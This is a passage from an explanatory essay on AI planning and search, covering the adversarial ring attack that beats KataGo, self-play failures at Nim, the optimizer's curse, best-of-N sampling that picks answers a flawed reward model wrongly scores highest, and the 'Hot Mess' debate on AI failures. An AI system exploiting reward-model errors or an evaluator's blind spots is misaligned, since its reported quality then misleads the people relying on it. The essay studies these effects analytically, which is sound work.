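These results count heavily against predicting a program's play from its goal and its strength. KataGo's goal was to win and it was far stronger than any human, yet it lost to an opponent that played worse than an amateur. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on Wang's team beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without computer help, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. In ring positions, KataGo isn't efficient relative to humans, since people who know the trick can predictably find better moves.

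It is less clear how far this extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. People had used KataGo since 2019 with no known case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses, which suggests that ordinary play seldom reaches such positions, though an attacker that trains against a program will reach them deliberately.

### A simple game that self-play learns badly

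KataGo has blind spots in Go, which is too complicated for anyone to solve, but Nim is simple enough to solve on paper. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the best move, write the heap sizes in binary and look at each column of digits. If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

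| Heap | Binary | After taking 2 from the first heap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 1 | 011 | 001 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 | 101 |
| Number of 1s in each column | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |

Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves every column even. Any move the opponent makes next will make at least one column odd again.

Bei Zhou and Søren Riis applied AlphaZero's method to Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022). The program learned to play well with few heaps, but its progress fell off sharply as they added more, and adjusting the settings didn't fix this. The size of the game alone can't be the reason, because seven heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 counters allow only 645,120 positions, which a computer can solve completely in moments.

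The obstacle is *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. In Go or chess, similar positions mostly have similar values, so a network can learn about one from another. In Nim, removing a single counter can turn a lost position into a won one, and who wins depends on all the heaps at once. A network that can't learn this pattern produces value estimates that are close to guesses. The search averages those estimates and chooses poor moves. The network then learns very little from the resulting games, so its estimates are no better at the start of the next round.

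Zhou and Riis also give chess positions in which Leela has difficulty finding the winning move for reasons related to parity. A hand-written program with the binary rule plays Nim perfectly without search, so the learned program's failure at Nim comes from one way of learning to plan. Someone who knew only that both programs were built to win, and that the winning strategy was easy to compute, would wrongly expect them to play alike.

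### Beating everyone without playing perfectly

Most of this evidence comes from positions chosen because they were difficult or because an exact answer existed. In ordinary games, imperfect programs beat everyone. Schaeffer and colleagues' checkers program, Chinook, was much stronger than every human by 1996, eleven years before they solved the game. Marion Tinsley, the player it had to overtake, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

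The results of games between programs also show that they are imperfect. In a game without chance or hidden information, perfect play from the same starting position always gives the same result. As Haque and colleagues point out, the strongest programs sometimes win and sometimes draw against themselves, so they must make mistakes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 100 chess games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the leading traditional program at the time. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, so at least one program made mistakes in some of the games.

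Still, 72 draws is a lot for two programs with so little in common. Stockfish then scored positions with hand-written rules and used a fast minimax search, while AlphaZero used a neural network and searched far fewer positions. Later programs of both kinds were also closely matched. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) reports that Leela scored about 59 per cent against Stockfish 13 while searching 1,500 positions a move, compared with Stockfish's 60,000.

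A draw doesn't show that the programs would choose the same moves, and researchers have mostly compared engines by results and errors, not by how often their moves match. The closest measurement comes from *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), which tested both programs on the same endings with three to five pieces. Without search, and with Stockfish's strength set to a rating of 2850, Stockfish spoiled 1.47 per cent of won positions and Leela 1.32 per cent. Both therefore kept the win in at least 97 per cent of these positions, even if they never erred in the same one. But the positions were simple, and many had several winning moves, so the programs may have kept the win by playing different moves.

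Stockfish and Leela were weak in different endings. In won positions with a rook on each side, Stockfish made about seven times as many mistakes as Leela, but with a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela made more than four times as many as Stockfish. Sadmine and colleagues then picked four sets of four-piece endings with statistically significant differences in error rate and let both programs search up to 400 positions. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

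## Whether more computation brings plans closer to the optimum

Extra computation helps some planners much more than others. Searching before each move made Stockfish and Leela far more accurate in simple chess endings, but KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack after very long searches. In several well-studied cases, extra computation makes the answer worse.

### Plans that improve while the program runs

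An *anytime algorithm* returns an answer whenever someone stops it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. Its performance curve plots average answer quality against running time.

The courier's three stops at 1, −2 and 5 are enough to draw such a curve. The six possible routes have lengths of 9, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 15. Suppose a planner keeps picking orders at random and remembers the shortest route so far:

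| Orders drawn | Average length of the best route so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 11.00 |
| 5 | 9.94 |
| 10 | 9.34 |
| 20 | 9.05 |

More draws never make the route longer, because the planner replaces a route only with a shorter one, but the improvement slows. The second draw saves a whole unit of driving, while draws 11 to 20 together save less than 0.3 units.

This planner converges on the optimum, meaning that its chance of having found the best route approaches 1 as it runs longer. This is because every draw has some chance of hitting the best route and the planner can compare route lengths. Rerunning weighted A\* with decreasing weights also ends at the optimum if the heuristic never overestimates, since the last run, with W = 1, is ordinary A\*. Hill climbing has no such guarantee, because once it is stuck on a route of length 12, it stays there.

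A planner that is guaranteed to converge on the optimum may still take too long to be useful. With 20 stops and ten million random orders drawn per second, the random planner needs about 3,850 years on average to find the best loop in either direction. Without a lower bound like the one for the Korean bar tour, it also couldn't confirm that the loop was optimal, so it would go on drawing.

A dispatcher who knows the performance curve can stop planning when the likely saving is no longer worth the wait, although deciding when to stop also takes computation.

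### Search and training in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Another program can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each network was from the optimum.

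The best networks matched perfect play. On the 9×9 board, this took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. But each added row and column multiplied the compute needed by seven. If that trend continued, an 11×11 board would take about six days and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years.

Jones also varied how much the networks searched during play. More search made a given network stronger until its strength levelled off. Training could replace search, so a network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same improvement, and suggested this might be so because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve moves in every position that might come up.

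A network with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games, until it neared perfect play. Jones noticed that a simple model gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has the highest one two-thirds of the time. Jones warned that the match between this model and the networks' results might be a coincidence. The model works in much the same way as the courier's planner drawing routes at random. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar returns to compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

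### Paying for more attempts

Language models can use extra computation to reason for longer or to attempt the same problem more times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so a second attempt raised the share solved from 13 to 17 per cent.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reports a much more expensive comparison. It uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open that August. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

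Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Four of them resolved nothing. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and Adamczewski and Bloom then gave it many more attempts, often with larger budgets:

| GPT-6 Astra | Main run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per attempt | $300 | Varied |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Conjectures resolved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
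| Average cost per resolution | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

Spending roughly eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many results. The comparison is loose because the extra attempts also used different software settings and some conjectures got more attempts than others.

The main run also included an accidental experiment. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the software counted its spending at an older model's prices. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to about $550. The extra money bought one more disproof, at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the main score. (It also means that the run really cost more than $20,000.)

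The value of another attempt depended heavily on the conjecture. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, which cost between $47 and $271 each. It proved two others in only one attempt out of three. It made 172 attempts on 56 more and resolved none. If an attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts will succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, that falls to 0.3 per cent, and it would take hundreds of attempts to have a substantial chance of success.

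On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the model's six disproofs of the one conjecture used three different arguments. Any valid proof meets the goal, so which one the model returned depended on how its search went.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. So at least a dozen of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to resolve in these attempts had proofs or disproofs that mathematicians or AI systems could find.

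Extra attempts at these conjectures may waste money, but they can't make the answer worse, because Lean rejects every faulty proof. Most planners, however, must rely on an evaluation function that is sometimes wrong.

### When a perfect search gives a worse answer

Fixing a planner's search errors can make its plans worse, because a search error sometimes hides an evaluation error. Translation software is an example.

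A neural translation model gives a probability to every possible next word and to ending the sentence. The score of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and its ending. There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so translation programs usually use beam search.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Adding a word can never raise a translation's score, so once the algorithm has one complete translation, it can discard every partial one that already scores lower. The algorithm is too slow for everyday use, but it let them count beam search's mistakes.

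Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences, but the highest-scoring translation often contained no words.

Suppose, for example, that a good translation has 20 words, and the model gives each a probability of one half because there is usually another acceptable way to continue. The whole translation then scores (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty sentence scores about ten times higher. A narrow beam drops the empty sentence at the first step because many first words are more likely than stopping there.

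A wider beam makes fewer search errors, but eventually the translations get worse. In a test on English and German, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that quality peaks when the beam keeps ten candidates. With wider beams, the translations become too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) concludes that researchers have to separate the model from the search to evaluate either properly.

These programs translated well partly because their searches missed the outputs the model scored highest. Someone who knew only the model's scores and assumed a perfect search would have wrongly predicted many blank translations.

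### The optimizer's curse

A search also finds its evaluation function's mistakes for a general statistical reason. Each additional plan it evaluates is another chance for an overestimated plan to score highest.

Suppose every available plan is truly worth 0. The planner's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard error of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −1 and 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate:

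| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

An example with 100 plans, all worth nothing, shows where such numbers come from. Each plan's estimated value has a 0.9938 probability of falling below 2.5, so the probability that all 100 do is 0.9938¹⁰⁰, or about 0.54. The best-looking plan therefore appears to be worth more than 2.5 nearly half the time.

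James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In *Goodness estimate biaser* (2016), Yudkowsky compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

In this example, the curse causes only disappointment, because every other plan would have been just as bad. It does real damage when some estimates are less reliable than others, since the planner then tends to favour the unreliable ones. Suppose the courier's firm has one familiar route and knows that it is worth 1. It also has some untried routes, all truly worth 0, with the same random errors as before:

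| Untried routes considered | Chance of choosing one of them | Average true worth of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Here more search makes the result steadily worse, even though no single estimate is biased.

Smith and Winkler propose lowering high estimates according to how unreliable they are. If the true values of the plans have variance a around some average, and the errors have variance b, the planner should multiply each estimate's distance from the average by a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, a plan estimated at 3 above average is treated as 1.5 above average. The untried routes above don't differ in true value, so a is 0, every estimate shrinks to 0, and the planner keeps the familiar route. The correction requires knowing roughly how large the errors are.

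### Picking the best of many answers

Developers often improve a language model's answers with *best-of-N sampling*. The model writes N answers to the same request, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model has learned to predict which answers people prefer, usually by training on people's choices between pairs of answers.

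Suppose one answer in ten is excellent and worth 1. One in a thousand is worthless but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the reward model. The rest are ordinary, worth 0.5, and score below the excellent ones.

| N | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.82 |
| 40 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
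| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

At first, drawing more answers helps mostly because the program finds excellent ones. Later, it has found plenty of those, and drawing more only makes it more likely to find a worthless one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can get worse in this way once N passes a threshold. They also observed this with real models on school mathematics problems. As N grew, the reward model's scores rose, while the share of correct answers first rose and then fell.

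More computation can't fully solve the problem, however cleverly a program uses it. Huang and colleagues proved that any method that only samples answers and scores them will, in the worst case, fall short of some better way of answering by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

on average. Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's ordinary answers. C measures how much more often the better way gives its answers than the base model does. If ε² is 0.01 and C is 16, the shortfall is at least 0.1. If C is 100, it is at least 0.25. The number of answers sampled doesn't appear in the formula.

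Their remedy penalises answers that the base model rarely gives, because the reward model's average error is a poor guide to its error on those answers. They proved that, with a suitable penalty, their method achieves the best possible guarantee and doesn't get worse as N grows.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends the simpler method. Adam Block also worked on the earlier paper. Sriraman and Block argue that a numerical "true reward" often means little, because people mostly say which of two answers is better. So they measured the win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the program's answer to an ordinary one. By this measure, no method has a better guarantee than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They add that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method or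 needed fewer samples to match it.

A large N is still harmful by their measure, so they also propose a penalty for when the selection makes an answer more than M times as likely as it was under the base model. Suppose that a strict limit of M = 10 replaces the penalty in the example above. Worthless answers can then make up at most 1 per cent of the results, however many the program draws, and excellent answers can make up the other 99 per cent. The average worth is then 0.99, which is higher than the average for the best value of N in the table. With M = 1,000, the limit would give no protection.

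Both papers therefore leave the user to choose a value for N or M. Choosing it well requires some way to check how good the answers really are, which the reward model can't provide.

### Games where looking further ahead hurts

The flaw in that reward model affected only one answer in a thousand. Errors spread evenly over all positions can also make deeper search harmful in a game, because minimax combines many estimates into one.

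Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in a simple game, searching more moves ahead could lead a program to choose worse moves, unless it searched to the end of the game. Two players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed 1s and 0s in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and throwing one half away. The last square left decides the winner. The program evaluates a position by counting the 1s that remain.

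A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each position has two possible moves. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If wins and losses occur at random and 61.8 per cent of positions at one depth are won, the same is true at every depth, since 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. Now suppose the evaluation function mislabels 10 per cent of positions at random:

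| Moves searched before evaluating | Positions the program mislabels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. To recognise the loss after searching one move, the program has to label both of those positions correctly. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it gets 19 per cent of lost positions wrong. It gets only about 7 per cent of won positions wrong, which is better than before, but there are too few of them to offset the extra errors on lost positions.

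Chess programs do benefit from deeper search. Nau traced the difference to whether positions close together in the tree have similar values. In a game where they tended to, he found that deeper search helped. If a chess player is a queen ahead, most of the positions a few moves later are also good for that player, so a single wrong estimate rarely changes the result. Nim is more like Nau's first game because its values change abruptly between neighbouring positions.

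### Longer reasoning and random errors

A language model's chain of reasoning can also go wrong at any step. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the errors that follow long reasoning are systematic or random.

Suppose a route really takes 60 minutes, and a dispatcher repeatedly asks two programs how long it takes. One always answers 70. The other answers 50 half the time and 70 the other half, so it is right on average. Both have an average squared error of 100, which the researchers' formula divides differently:

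error = bias² + variance

The error of the program that always answers 70 is all bias, while the other program's error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

In the study, several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, attempted each task at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the share of the error that was random rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

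Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a clearly higher random share but about the same accuracy.

Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy, and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may be a sign that an attempt is going badly, while a larger budget may let the model notice and correct mistakes. However, Hägele and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

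Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

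Averaging several answers was the most dependable way to reduce random errors with extra computation. With up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias didn't change. In the driving-time example, averaging would correct the program that alternates between 50 and 70 but not the one that always answers 70. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo its actions and try again.

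The paper concluded more broadly that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the share of error that is random doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely "incoherent", though it hardly ever goes wrong. In replies to the post, the researchers accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing name and revised their wording, but they stood by the link between longer reasoning and random errors.

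RobertM also argued that a systematic error may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The courier's nearest-first planner has the right goal, but it returns the route of length 11 every time, so its error is entirely bias. The bias that Hägele and colleagues measured therefore includes algorithmic bias, which their method can't separate from bias caused by a mistaken goal.

Two other critics questioned the explanation for the random errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions and not from the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that information from early in a long task may lose its influence later. It proposes testing this by repeating the important information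 just before the model decides and seeing whether the errors disappear.

### When more computation does help

More computation should improve a plan when the planner's model of the world is accurate, the planner can check which of two plans is better, and its search can reach the better plans. Attempts to prove the Erdős conjectures in Lean come close to meeting all three conditions, since Lean's rules are exact, its checker accepts only valid proofs, and the model could write any proof. Even so, all 172 attempts failed, because a search that can reach a proof may still be very unlikely to find it.

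If a planner's map shows a closed bridge as open, further search only improves a route that nobody can drive. More time also doesn't help when the search can't reach the better plans. AlphaTensor, for example, could not have found AlphaEvolve's algorithm by running longer, because its list of moves left out numbers that the algorithm needed.

The more a planner searches, the more accurately it needs to check plans. The reward model in the best-of-N example misjudged only one answer in a thousand, which was accurate enough for choosing among 40 answers but far too inaccurate for choosing among 5,000. A developer who gives a planner a hundred times more computation may therefore also have to improve its evaluation function, or the extra search will mostly find plans that the function wrongly rates highly.

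## Whether a general-purpose planner can choose the best search for itself

The courier's nearest-first planner returns a route of length 11 when the shortest has length 9. A cleverer planner might find this out for itself. It could solve a few small rounds exactly, compare those routes with its usual ones and switch to a better search. This suggests an objection to the claim that a planner's answers depend on its search:

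1. An algorithmic bias that makes plans worse costs the planner utility.
2. A capable planner can detect such a bias.
3. It will then change its search to remove the bias.
4. In the end, its plans depend only on its goal and its model of the world.

Planners do already adapt their search to each new problem, by making their own heuristics.

### Heuristics from easier problems

A planner that accepts any problem can't come with a heuristic for each one, so it needs a general way to make them. The usual method is *relaxation*. The planner drops some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the cost of that solution to estimate the cost of solving the original. Straight-line distance, for example, is the length of the shortest route for a car that can ignore the roads.

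Most general planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving a relaxed problem, in which actions never make anything false. Geffner's *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* gives an example with three blocks, where A is on B, C is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C and C on A. One solution to the relaxed problem moves A onto C, C onto A, and then B onto C. This is physically impossible, but it takes three actions, the same number as the best real plan. By always making the move with the lowest estimate, the planner solves this problem without exploring any alternatives.

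The same relaxation works less well for the courier, who starts at 0 and has stops at 1, −2 and 5. In the relaxed problem, the van is still at 0 after driving to −2. The distance to −2 is 2, and the distance from 0 through 1 to 5 is another 5, for a total of 7. The real total is 9, because the van has to drive back from −2.

| First stop | Estimated distance left | True distance left |
|---|---|---|
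| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| −2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |

The heuristic gives all three first moves the same value, so it doesn't steer greedy search away from the mistake of starting with stop 1. A general method for making heuristics can therefore have a general bias, which in this case is to leave out the moves needed to go back.

Finding an optimal solution to the relaxed problem is also hard, so many planners accept any solution to it. Their estimates can then be too high, and Geffner notes that such heuristics are good for finding plans but not optimal ones.

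### Heuristics that fit many goals

Relaxation may also explain how people cope with so many kinds of task. In the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) describes someone with a full calendar who needs groceries. There are plenty of shops but few free hours, so the person first picks a time, ignoring everything else, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. If they buy frozen food, they must also go straight home afterwards.

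Picking the time first works equally well for meetings, workouts and trips to the cinema, because the person's other commitments make time scarce whatever the activity. Somebody with few commitments would need a different heuristic for the same activity. johnswentworth concludes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. One reason is that the same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, limit most plans.

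This argument partly supports the objection. If a heuristic serves many goals, it is worth putting a lot of work into improving it. But any bias in the heuristic will also affect plans for many goals. For example, someone who always picks the time first will sometimes choose an hour when the only shop with the right ingredient is closed, whatever the ingredient is for.

The best heuristic can also depend on the search algorithm. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) studied how people divide a task into subgoals. For example, someone who rarely walks from work to the post office may find it easier to plan a route through a familiar café, even if it isn't the quickest. In a simple grid, a subgoal halfway to the destination saved work for a search that examined the nearest squares first, but it slowed a random walk because such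 a walk often reaches the destination without passing the halfway point. A planner that changes its search may therefore have to change its subgoals too.

### Whether training produces search

Training adjusts an ordinary neural network's numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody writes a search algorithm into the network, and researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce one.

johnswentworth expects that it often will. He argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one search procedure for many goals is more compact than a separate response to every situation. Such a procedure can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

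Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that training doesn't favour internal search, replied that the existence of general methods for making heuristics had changed his mind considerably. He still rejected the argument from compactness. If trained networks were compact, he wrote, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance fell sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought a factor of two was already a lot. Thane Ruthenis gave a reason to expect internal search that doesn't depend on compactness, which is that systems keep meeting unfamiliar problems, and a system that has only memorised responses will fail at them.

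Sceptics also point out that search takes a lot of computation, while training rewards networks that get good answers with little. This objection is strong against generating whole plans and testing them one by one, but weaker against a search that first satisfies the tightest constraint and then fills in the details, as in the grocery example.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best-studied case is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in 2019. The network learns by trial and error, with no built-in search algorithm or model of the game.

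Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside the network. They trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push a box from each square. The predicted pushes formed paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level, the network started to form a short path, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal plan, the network's moves changed to match, so the plan helped cause the moves.

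In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) let their network process the first position several times before moving. Six of these extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, but more than 16 gave slightly worse results than the best setting. The extra steps mostly prevented hasty moves. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, without it the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

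The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Its internal plan improves about 60 per cent faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted results and picks the best. They found no sign that the network gives each plan a value, though they have low confidence in this. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced part of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time. If the path hits an obstacle,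 a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over. Stronger paths also suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

The weights that continue a path in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight on. This preference is partly useful, because the player has to walk round a box to push it in a new direction. But it also biases the search in a way that no one chose and that isn't part of the scoring rules.

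Extra thinking steps couldn't fix every weakness. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards than it had trained on. It solved long zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. In the later work, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable, and the network solved a 40×40 level. The network could not make that change itself while playing.

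These experiments show that training can produce planning, but they are weaker evidence that it can produce general-purpose search. The network can handle new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, but its goal is always to put boxes on targets.

### What a computation is worth

The network's circles cost it points now in return for a better plan later. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account of this trade in 1991. In the version in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing:

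value of computation = expected utility of the choice after computing − expected utility of the choice without it − cost

Suppose a planner must choose between plan A, which is worth 5, and plan B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. B is worth 4 on average, so without further computation the planner picks A and gets 5. If it computes B's value first, it takes B when the value is 8 and A when it is 0. The expected result is then (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5, which is 1.5 more than without the computation.

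| Cost of checking B | Expected result with the check | Without the check | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | Check |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | Take A |

When checking subtracts 2 from the payoff, the planner always takes A and misses the 8 in half the cases, which is the right policy given that deduction. When checking subtracts 1, the same planner takes B half the time. Its goal and model are the same in both cases, so an observer who knew only those couldn't predict which plan it would choose.

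A computation that can't change the choice is worthless. If B were worth either 0 or 4, the planner would take A whatever the check showed. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues review models that use this principle to determine which branches people should think about. People also take shortcuts. In one experiment the paper covers, people tended to stop exploring branches that looked unpromising, even though the best sequence of moves included a large early loss.

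The principle has improved some planners. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) describes versions of Monte Carlo tree search that choose which first move to sample by the expected value of the information gained. This small change gave significantly better results. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models, with the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has positive value.

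### Choosing how to think also takes thought

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Suppose checking B reduces the payoff by 1, as before, and working out whether the check is worthwhile reduces it by another 0.6. A planner that does both gets 6.5 − 1 − 0.6 = 4.9 on average, slightly less than the 5 it would get by taking A immediately. It might avoid this by first considering whether to work out the value of the check, but that would take computation too, and so on without end.

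*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, since a good planner without it may reach the same answer with less work. A limited amount of metareasoning tends to work best.

A common compromise is *myopic* metareasoning, which considers only the immediate benefit of the next computation and so can stop too early. Suppose A is worth 6, and B's value is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4. Checking one part can at best raise B's expected value to 6, which only ties with A, so a myopic planner finds no benefit in checking and never starts. But if both parts are 4, B is worth 8. Checking the first part, and the second only if the first is 4, improves the expected result by 0.5. Deducting 0.1 for each check made reduces that gain by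 only 0.15 on average. The myopic rule avoids the regress, but it biases the planner against plans whose value becomes clear only after several checks.

Another way to stop the regress is to do the computationally heavy reasoning in advance. If a designer does the equivalent of 1,000 units of work to find a good rule and the planner uses it a million times, that work averages a thousandth of a unit per use. The rule can also come from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method for choosing between whole problem-solving strategies. After using a strategy, the planner can see how good the result was and how long it took, so it can learn to predict both. The Sokoban network's walking in circles seems to be a similar learned rule, which determines when the network delays without a separate calculation.

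Bounded optimality ends the regress in principle. It compares whole programs, including any time they spend deciding how to think, so there is no further level to optimise. Somebody still has to find the best program, which might do a lot of metareasoning or none.

In all three cases, the rule is fixed before the planner receives the problem, so how well the rule works depends on whether the problem resembles the ones it was made for.

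### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this dependence precise. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. They compared algorithms by how many different options each has to test, ignoring the computation used to choose them, and assumed that an algorithm learns an option's value only by testing it.

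Suppose there are three plans in a row, each either good or bad, and a planner has time to test two. A "near" planner and a "far" planner both test plan 1 first. If it is bad, the near planner tests plan 2 next, and the far planner tests plan 3. In six of the eight possible patterns of good and bad plans, plan 2 matches at least one of its neighbours, and in the other two, good and bad alternate.

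| Patterns | Near planner finds a good plan | Far planner finds a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| Six in which plan 2 matches a neighbour | 4 | 5 |
| Two that alternate | 2 | 1 |
| All eight | 6 | 6 |

If neighbouring plans tend to be alike, the far planner is better, because a bad plan 1 suggests that plan 2 is bad too. It loses exactly this advantage on the other two patterns. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that an algorithm's performance generally depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. He doesn't claim that all problems really are equally likely.

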